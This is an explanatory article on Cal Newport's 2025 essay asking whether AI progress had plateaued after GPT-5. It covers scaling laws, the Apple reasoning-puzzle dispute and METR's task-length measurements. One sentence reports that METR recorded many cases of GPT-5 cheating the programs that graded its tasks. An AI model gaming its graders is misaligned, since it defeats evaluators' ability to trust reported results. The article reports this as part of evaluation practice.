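# Cal Newport's "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the dispute over an AI plateau

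## The essay and the release of GPT-5

"What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" is an essay by the American computer scientist Cal Newport about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The New Yorker published it on August 12, 2025, five days after OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released its model GPT-5. Many people had expected GPT-5 to be a great advance on earlier models, and it disappointed a good number of them. Newport asked whether large language models would get much better soon, and he leaned towards thinking they would not.

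Newport is a professor at Georgetown University and, according to his *Biographical Information*, a long-time contributing writer for The New Yorker. His best-known books, including *Deep Work* and *Digital Minimalism*, are about attention and distraction. He describes his academic research as the theory of distributed systems, so he wrote about language models as a reporter with technical training, not as someone who builds them. He wrote the essay for the column Open Questions, filling in for its usual writer, Joshua Rothman.

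Newport retold the essay's argument on his own website, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were so much better than earlier models because OpenAI had made them bigger and trained them on more text. Sometime after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, further increases in size began to bring smaller improvements. From about the autumn of 2024, the companies therefore focused on refining models they already had, which raised scores on particular tests but produced no new general leap. In his account, GPT-5 was a result of this refinement, a little better in some uses and worse in others. Newport concluded that the tools would keep improving gradually and that readers could safely ignore technology executives' more dramatic predictions for now.

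### How a language model is made

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which at first encode nothing useful. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software compares them with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the predictions more accurate. The model learns grammar, geography and programming this way, without being taught each one separately, because they help it predict text.

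The case for making models bigger rested on a scaling law, an observed relationship between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Researchers published such a curve in 2020, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit it, which made the industry quite confident that the next, larger model would fit it too.

Post-training then refines the pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers to a problem and the training software adjusts it toward those that earn a reward, such as code that passes its tests. This works best where a machine can check the result, so mathematics and programming have gained from it more obviously than essay writing. Companies also use it to make reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps and use more computation before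 they answer. Inside Privacy, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes them as generating and comparing several possible outcomes before settling on one. OpenAI's o1 and o3, the best-known examples before GPT-5, date from the period when, by Newport's account, progress had slowed.

Newport compared the two stages to work on a car: pre-training builds it, and post-training "soups it up". GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and when the next, faster car failed to arrive, the industry started tuning the ones it had. Since a tuned sedan is still a sedan, the comparison implies that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has from pre-training. Whether it also adds new ones is disputed, and answering that would require studying the models. Much of the later disagreement with Newport is about this question.

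### What people expected, and what they got

People expected a lot from a model named GPT-5. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls that GPT-2, in 2019, could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could follow instructions to some extent, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and help with computer programming. GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the project was late and straining OpenAI's computing capacity. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap, and in April he announced a further delay.

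Meanwhile, the heads of the large AI companies were making big claims. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The same week, he told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that AI was "starting to get better than humans at almost all intellectual tasks". The next month Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in his July 30 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was "now in sight".

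Amodei was warning about what could happen, though CNN (2025) pointed out that he cited no research for the 50% figure and had a product to sell. Altman and Zuckerberg were describing how close they thought a goal was. None of the three had said that GPT-5 in particular would bring about what he had described. Altman came closest on launch day, when he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Anyone with a ChatGPT account could test that claim the same evening, unlike a forecast about 2030.

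On August 7, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a group of models working together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence" over the company's earlier models, with record scores in several subjects, and described three parts: a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It was meant to replace a menu of confusingly named models that Altman himself called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that software developers, who reach the model through a separate service, received the reasoning model directly, without the router. As a result, people who discussed "GPT-5" that week were often talking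 about different models.

On launch day, the part of the router that switches between models broke down. According to VentureBeat, Altman said that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. VentureBeat also collected examples of the model getting simple algebra wrong. Even a working router could cause problems. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested that the system might send parts of one query to different models and combine answers that did not agree, though he could not confirm it.

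The angriest complaints were about OpenAI's removal of older models from ChatGPT at the launch, including GPT-4o, which had been the default. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all"; an account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5. Many users protested on the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some had lost a working routine, or suspected that the router was giving them cheaper models. Others had lost what felt to them like company. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, and Fortune (2025) quotes a user who wrote of losing "my only friend overnight".

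OpenAI staff held a public question session on Reddit the next day, August 8, and GPT-4o was the biggest recurring theme, as TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reported. Altman conceded that the rollout had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for" and promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By August 12, the day Newport's essay appeared, all paying users had it in their menu again. Altman later told reporters over dinner that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout". The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o again on February 13, 2026, by which time the petition to keep it had 21,900 signatures, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*

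Newport mentions that petition in his account of the launch, when it had a little over 4,000 names. It provides almost no evidence about the state of AI. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so the signers were about six in every million, and they mostly wanted GPT-4o's manner of speaking back. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering than GPT-4o, and people can dislike that change whether or not the new model is better at mathematics.

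Other critics addressed GPT-5's ability, and their complaint is harder to dismiss. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told Goldman that every earlier step in the series had been a massive jump, but "Four to five was not noticeably better." You said that the capacity of single models had been "saturating" over the past year. The most quoted verdict came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence by growth alone. In his August 9 post, *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, Marcus listed failures at chess, reading images and counting, and called the model barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the month before. He also reported that on the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14%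 within an hour.

Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model", and that people might have accepted an incremental update had Altman not promised so much more. Wildeford, who expected fast progress to continue, was also underwhelmed by the model, and experts he trusted found it "meh". But he thought it fell about where earlier trends pointed, and that it mostly benefited ordinary users, about 98% of whom paid nothing and now had something faster and easier to use. He suggested that o1, the first reasoning model, deserved the name GPT-5 more. His suggestion has some merit, because OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A user who had followed them all was comparing GPT-5 with a four-month-old model, while Newport's readers, hearing "GPT-4 to GPT-5", would naturally think of all the progress since March 2023.

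### Three claims in one

The essay's question, whether AI will get much better, covers at least three claims. The narrowest is a pre-training slowdown, in which larger pre-training runs no longer bring the gains they once did. A capability plateau is a much broader claim, that models as a whole will improve only slowly for some years, however companies train them. The third is a limited economic effect, in which language models support a modest market and do not massively disrupt employment. Newport covered all three within a few minutes on public radio, in NSPR's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025). He said that making models bigger "has stopped working across the board", that what replaced it was "more incremental", and that "the technology is not there" for the mass unemployment Amodei forecast. Neither of the later claims follows from the one before it without further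 argument, although this presentation makes them sound as if they do.

Wildeford more or less accepted that pre-training had slowed, but still expected progress. He counted four ways to improve a model: more pre-training, more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and a better harness, the software that lets the model use tools, run code and work through many steps. He compared this to a rocket that has burned out its first stage while the others keep firing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is consistent with this view. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's scientists found that improvements came increasingly from post-training, and in the same period they saw the greatest progress in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation. To conclude from a pre-training slowdown that AI will plateau, Newport must also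 assume that gains from post-training are narrow and will stay narrow. That was reasonable to suspect in August 2025. Wildeford himself did not know whether reinforcement learning would carry over to work that a machine cannot easily grade, and he found that GPT-5's prose got worse when it thought for longer.

A capability plateau would not guarantee a limited economic effect. One commenter on Newport's post compared AI to electricity, for which people kept finding thousands of uses long after its discovery. If companies need a decade to work out what the models of 2025 can do, those models could change a great many jobs without improving. Newport partly concedes this, since he told NSPR that he expected more tools fitted to particular jobs and that AI would become more useful to ordinary people. A plateau would, however, undermine Amodei's forecast, because in the scenario Axios set out,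 models match and then beat human performance at more and more tasks.

The economic claim could also be true without a plateau. Computers improved enormously in the 1980s and 1990s and reshaped office work, yet labour productivity grew by only 2% to 3%, as the labour economist Aaron Sojourner told CNN. So a weak effect on the economy is poor evidence that the technology has stopped improving. Newport gave a questionable answer when the radio host asked him about an MIT report that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He blamed unreliable models, which may well be part of the reason, but a pilot can also fail because the company chose the wrong task or its staff never changed how they work.

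## Newport's case for a plateau and the sources behind it

In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argues that if larger models no longer bring large gains, anyone who still forecasts superintelligence within a few years needs a new reason, because the old one rested largely on the curve that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. This argument could hold even if GPT-5 were a rather good model. But each step relies on particular sources, and some of them do not fully support the conclusions he draws from them.

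### The 2020 scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2, and recorded the loss of each. Loss measures prediction error: the less probability a model gave to the word that actually came next, the higher its loss. The team, which included Amodei, found that loss fell along a power law as they added parameters, text or compute. For compute, spent as efficiently as possible, the formula is

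L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million times as much.

| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
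|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training text | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

Each row applies only when nothing else is in short supply. If a company enlarges only the model or only the training text, the gains shrink faster.

Newport describes a power law as "an aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick". A hockey stick runs flat and then shoots upward, whereas this curve drops quickly at first and then flattens. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their discussion that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale", because the relations are power laws. The mistake matters because Newport later treats diminishing returns, which the scaling law predicts, as a sign that it "wasn't a law after all". Showing that the law had failed would require evidence that a large model's loss was higher than the formula gives, and Newport cites no measurement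 of loss.

Newport could reply that he meant ability, not loss. Kaplan and colleagues allowed for this, since they thought smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in capability. They also expected larger models to perform better. But their formula predicts only loss, and they left open whether lower loss would keep translating into better performance on useful tasks. In his car comparison, Newport says they predicted that more pre-training would produce more powerful cars, which is much more definite than what they wrote.

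Newport also makes a smaller mistake when he calls GPT-3 "ten times larger" than GPT-2. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so GPT-3 was about 117 times larger. By the formula for parameters, a model ten times larger has 16% less loss, and one 117 times larger has about 30% less. The improvement that so impressed people therefore took a much larger increase in size than his readers would think. Repeating it from GPT-3 would take a model with about 20 trillion parameters, so progress from size alone could easily have slowed even if the scaling law still held.

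Newport's case is stronger when he quotes the paper's appendix of caveats, where the team admitted that they did "not have a solid theoretical understanding" of any of their laws and that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust them. He could have made more use of the main text, which includes a rough estimate of where scaling would end, even though the paper supposedly convinced the industry that scaling was endless. The team worked out that their own formulas must eventually contradict each other, because at a large enough scale the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the available text would allow. They put that point at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that a model might by then have learned all the reliable information available in text.

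Marcus made a related point in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, where he called scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever". Newport recounts how Altman, Musk and others ridiculed him for it. Marcus was right on this narrow point, and specialists now describe scaling laws in similar terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Researchers revised the 2020 law the same year that Marcus wrote. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most extra compute on a larger model, advice that led to models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The Chinchilla paper of 2022 found instead that model size and the amount of training text should both double for every fourfold increase in compute, as DeepLearning.AI's *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* explains.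 Still, a warning that a trend might not last forever doesn't establish when it will end, and GPT-4 had yet to come out.

### The slowdown after GPT-4

Newport's evidence that the trend ended comes mostly from press reports of November 2024. The most important is Palazzolo's article in The Information, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, which described a model code-named Orion. According to the passage Newport quotes, Orion did better than OpenAI's earlier models, but the gain was "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds, from the same report, that Orion was better at language but not reliably better at programming. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous staff also told reporters that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training.

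Newport writes of "Orion's failure" but gives no test score. He had better evidence available by August 2025, since OpenAI had released Orion that February as GPT-4.5, which he does not mention. He also omits a likely cause. Marketing AI Institute quotes a passage in which people familiar with the work said developers had "largely squeezed as much out of" public text as they could. If so, Orion may have lacked enough new text to match its larger size, and Kaplan and colleagues had predicted shrinking gains in that case. A shortage of text is a real obstacle, but it does not mean the scaling law has stopped working, and companies can address it in different ways.

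Some OpenAI staff disputed the whole story. One wrote on November 10 that training larger models for longer was "absolutely still a thing", and that the o1 models had added a second kind of scaling, using more computation when answering. An employee has obvious reasons to say so, but the post also shows that o1 existed before December, when Newport says OpenAI released it in response to Orion's disappointing results. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September, two months before the Orion report. Research on reasoning models was already producing results by then, so the picture of engineers who became mechanics because they could no longer build cars is too simple.

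The best-placed person Newport quotes is Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, who told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that "Everyone is looking for the next thing." His view carries weight because he had done so much to make models larger, but he was describing a search for a new method and did not predict that it would fail. Newport also quotes Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, announcing "the emergence of a new scaling law" that same autumn. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a December 2024 reply to the technology journalist Casey Newton, instead cites Nadella as a witness to diminishing returns. Newport and Marcus can both be right, because Nadella seems to have thought that one way of improving models was fading as another took over. That supports a pre-training slowdown and counts against a capability plateau.

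Marcus claimed less in that reply than Newport's essay might suggest. He wrote that "Diminishing returns doesn't mean zero improvement" and that progress had slowed, with smaller gains than between 2020 and 2022. His example was Google's Gemini 2, which scored 35.1 on the benchmark LiveBench, compared with 34.3 for Gemini 1.5.

Grok 3 is the closest thing to an experiment in Newport's essay. xAI pre-trained it on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with many times the computing power that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. By Newport's account, it "failed to outperform its competitors significantly", and xAI then relied on post-training for Grok 4. This suggests that more chips alone could no longer give a company a clear lead. But it is a weak test of scaling, because a scaling law compares larger and smaller models trained in the same way, and Newport compares Grok 3 with other companies' models,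 some of which had already undergone heavy post-training. xAI had also started later than its rivals, so matching them may have been a large improvement on its own earlier work.

Together, these reports make it likely that several companies got less from larger pre-training runs in 2024 than they had hoped. In the essay, Newport mostly claims no more than this, writing that progress "seemed to slow". In the August 23 radio interview, which NSPR carried, he went further, saying that scaling no longer worked for anyone. He also moved the first signs of a slowdown back to late 2023 or early 2024, although in the essay Altman is still promising his staff a much better model in the spring of 2024. Newport cited nothing in the eleven days between the essay and the interview that explains the stronger wording.

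### Are the gains from post-training narrow?

Newport needs evidence about post-training to argue from a pre-training slowdown to a plateau. He accepts that GPT-5 writes better code than earlier models, but says that the improvements "feel narrow". Some of his evidence is informal. The YouTuber Mrwhosetheboss found that GPT-5 made a better chess game with Pokémon pieces than an earlier model did, but a worse birthday invitation. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful than the 2024 ones. For firmer evidence, Newport turns to two research papers that had drawn a lot of attention that summer.

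The first, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), uses four puzzles, chosen because the researchers could control their difficulty and models were less likely to have seen the answers. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size, and a program checked every move. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, they compared a reasoning version with an ordinary one.

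On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. They produced less reasoning text as they neared the point where they collapsed, although they were well under their length limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the models still collapsed at about the same point.

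Newport reports the collapse but leaves out the middle range of difficulty, where the reasoning versions solved more puzzles than the ordinary ones with the same amount of computation. That result is relevant to his argument because post-training had raised the difficulty at which the collapse happened.

Critics answered Apple within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, made two main objections. First, long Hanoi solutions run into output limits, and models sometimes stopped with a remark about not making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he acknowledged running few trials. Second, Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors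 and their agents share a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

Apple's researchers accepted the second objection. In a revised version of November 2025, they dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and pointed out that most models already failed at three pairs, where 11 moves are enough. They did not accept the first objection. In the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any limit. Lawsen's corrected arithmetic supports them, since a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks. His test with programs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model may have learned it. Writing the program also does not show that the model can carry out the moves.

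A Spanish team then reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025). They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the problem of long answers, but the model still broke down at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs, but those large cases used a boat for four, which makes the puzzle easy at any size. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

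So part of Apple's result survived, and the dispute moved to what it means. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, published a month after Newport's essay, offered an explanation that is much less damaging to the models. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it would finish a 5-disk Hanoi puzzle 73% of the time, an 8-disk puzzle 8% of the time and a 10-disk puzzle almost never. A sharp collapse can therefore come from small, steady errors in execution. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is

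H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, makes the possible task ten times longer.

To test execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total. Without reasoning text, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps in one go, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5's reasoning model more than 2,100. Adding numbers is very different from office work, and the simple formula does not explain all of Apple's results: Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Still, the model that Newport took as a sign of stagnation showed a large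 gain in general reliability, on a task it had probably not been specially trained for.

The argument over Apple's paper was still going a year later. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the results "wrong" and blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, saying that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks Apple found a real limit on how many steps a model can follow, which newer models have pushed back unevenly without necessarily learning the underlying method. The two accounts disagree about what happens inside a model, but they are closer on the question that matters for a plateau, because in both the point of collapse has moved.

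The second paper Newport cites, from another group at Arizona State, supports him even less. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations, moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet and shifting the letters' positions in the string. They also learned to write out the intermediate steps when a problem combined two operations. They scored 100% on combinations they had seen in training, 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations, and zero when an operation was itself new. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five. A tiny amount of further training on the new cases, about 0.015% of the data, fixed the failure on new combinations.

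Newport concludes from this that "what A.I. companies call reasoning" is, in the researchers' phrase, "a brittle mirage". But the experiments he cites did not use any company's reasoning model. The software engineer Sean Goedecke pointed out in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that the model had about 600,000 parameters and had not been trained on human language. GPT-3 was nearly 300,000 times larger. Goedecke also argued that real reasoning models abandon a failing approach and start again, often with a word like "wait", and that the letter puzzles did not allow for this. He added that people also do badly on unfamiliar problems, and that the researchers never compared the model's performance with theirs.

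In a May 2026 revision, Zhao and colleagues partly answered the objection about size. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and further trained two existing models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter puzzles. All behaved in much the same way. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial tasks may not capture the richness of ordinary language, and that nobody outside the companies knows what data the large commercial models were trained on. Goedecke's point about changing course still stands, and it seems more important than the objection about size.

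Newport could not have known about the later tests and revisions, but Lawsen's comment had been public for two months when the essay appeared, and the first version of the Spanish study had come out in July. Newport presents the Apple result without mentioning that anyone had disputed it.

### The sceptics and their advice

Newport interviewed three people about AI's future and introduces all three as sceptics. Marcus contributes the most, with the 2022 warning, the verdict on GPT-5 and the remark about companies. He has relevant expertise and a long record of predictions. In his reply to Casey Newton, he conceded that models had beaten one test of common sense, the Winograd schemas, sooner than he had imagined, and wrote that he had "a horse in the race". He is also not quite independent of Newport's other evidence. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he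 had already presented the Apple paper as confirmation of a weakness he had been describing for decades. Readers who treat the paper and Marcus's comments as separate evidence may therefore count one line of argument twice.

According to figures Newport attributes to Ed Zitron, a technology analyst and podcast host, the seven largest American technology companies spent $560 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 18 months and earned about $35 billion from AI. Zitron expects the market for the technology to be small. His figures are a reason to worry about the companies' shares, but they aren't evidence about what the next model will be able to do. Investors can overspend on a technology that keeps improving, as they did on railways in the nineteenth century.

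The essay's conclusion fits least well with the views of the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the critique *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. She told Newport that the effects would depend on how many managers "fall for the hype" and reorganise work around AI. On her view, a poor technology could still do great damage to people's jobs, whereas Newport goes on to describe a modest effect.

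No one in the essay gets to answer the critics. Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Nadella appear only through earlier statements, usually to investors or the press, and the statistician Nate Silver appears only for a joke at Zitron's expense. Newport might have asked Kaplan whether the 2020 law had failed, or asked a forecaster with no financial stake in A.I. why progress might continue. Instead, readers must choose between executives who exaggerate and critics who recognize the exaggeration, which naturally favors the critics.

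Newport's closing advice is more cautious than the rest of the essay. He wants people to use "this reprieve" to write effective regulation and develop digital ethics, because disruption may still come. Marcus thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could arrive as early as the 2030s with new techniques. He has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Newport adds that the money now going into language models might help pay for such methods. The plateau Newport describes could therefore end in less than ten years. His advice does not really depend on a plateau, because governments would have had less time to prepare and more reason to start if progress had not slowed.

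## The case that progress had not stalled

Newport's critics mostly agreed that GPT-5 had been a letdown, but they thought people had compared it with the wrong models. Several also argued that GPT-5 could not show whether making models larger still brought large gains, because OpenAI had not built it by making a larger model.

### GPT-5 beside GPT-4

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded to Newport, New Scientist and the Financial Times in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. He argued that people compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. GPT-3 was 34 months old when GPT-4 appeared, and the first ChatGPT used methods that OpenAI had released nearly a year earlier. The YouTuber whose tests Newport describes likewise compared GPT-5 with a recent model, o4-mini-high, which was less than four months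 old, as well as with GPT-4o.

GPT-5 looks much more impressive when compared with GPT-4 itself. The maximum input rose from 33,000 tokens to 400,000, and the price of processing a million tokens fell from $37.50 to $3.44. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Lovely gives scores of 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, an improved GPT-4 from late 2023, and 65% for GPT-5. That gain is hard to call small, though some of it probably came from better harnesses.

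New Scientist had reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. When Lovely asked which benchmarks, the article's author named two, including MMLU, a broad quiz of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86%. That 42-point gain left only 14 points to the maximum, so no later model could match it. A benchmark is called saturated when scores are too close to the maximum for large gains to be possible. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU before GPT-5 came out, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

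Counting wrong answers avoids part of the difficulty. GPT-4 made a quarter as many errors on MMLU as GPT-3, and o3 made half as many as GPT-4, so the later improvement still looks smaller. On HumanEval, the programming test that New Scientist's author also named, the later improvement looks larger. GPT-3 solved none of its problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%, so failures fell by two thirds and then by four fifths. These scores are therefore poor evidence of a slowdown, as Lovely said, and no better as evidence against one.

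Newport relied on neither test. He wrote that nobody had needed a bar chart to see how big an advance GPT-4 was, which is probably his best answer to Lovely. Lovely replied that frequent releases had made the gains feel ordinary, and that the largest recent ones, in mathematics and programming, were mostly invisible to non-experts. That explains why people were unimpressed, but it also partly supports Newport's consistent claim that the gains were narrow.

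### The length of task a model can finish

Lovely preferred a measure that does not saturate so quickly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take around 30 hours. They paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and recorded how long successful attempts took. Then they ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

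p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

A 50% success rate is a low standard. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, this would mean 80% success on tasks of about 27 minutes and 25% on tasks of eight hours. Success also varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed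 on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Gain over the model above | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 36-fold | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25-fold | 6.2 |

The gains in the table are Epoch AI's; calculating them from the rounded horizons would give 33 and 27. Lovely conceded that the figures suggest "a relative slowdown", though he noted that GPT-5 had come after a shorter wait. But the horizon doubled every 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. These numbers show no slowdown, though the difference is too small to show an acceleration. Users who were astonished when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in 2023 had seen the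 horizon grow only about eightfold, from 36 seconds.

Epoch AI also compared the two generations on ordinary benchmarks and found dramatic gains both times. It deliberately chose well-known tests that the earlier model had struggled with, which nearly guarantees a large gain. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that GPT-5 was a big step up from GPT-4, but it doesn't reliably show which of the two steps was bigger. Epoch AI called its approach naive and the exercise subjective. It also warned that moving from 90% to 95% may be harder than moving from 50% to 55%, although both are gains of five points.

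Newport's side can fairly object that METR measured time horizons where post-training works best, on self-contained tasks that a program can grade. METR itself warns that most jobs are messier, that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and that horizons across all valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. A model may also cheat a grading program. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records many cases of GPT-5 doing so, which is why METR's staff review suspicious runs. Newport told NPR's Scott Detrow that business tools became unreliable as soon as they left "very narrow applications", which is consistent with a model failing half of its two-hour tasks.

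Unreliable models can still improve quickly. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness, using 16 features such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, as Newport would expect, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. The researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks, though they could not rule out slower progress on the full work of a software engineer.

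### GPT-5 was not a larger model

Newport treated GPT-5 as the latest sign that the scaling law was faltering. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 was not larger, its results could not show how well a larger model would perform.

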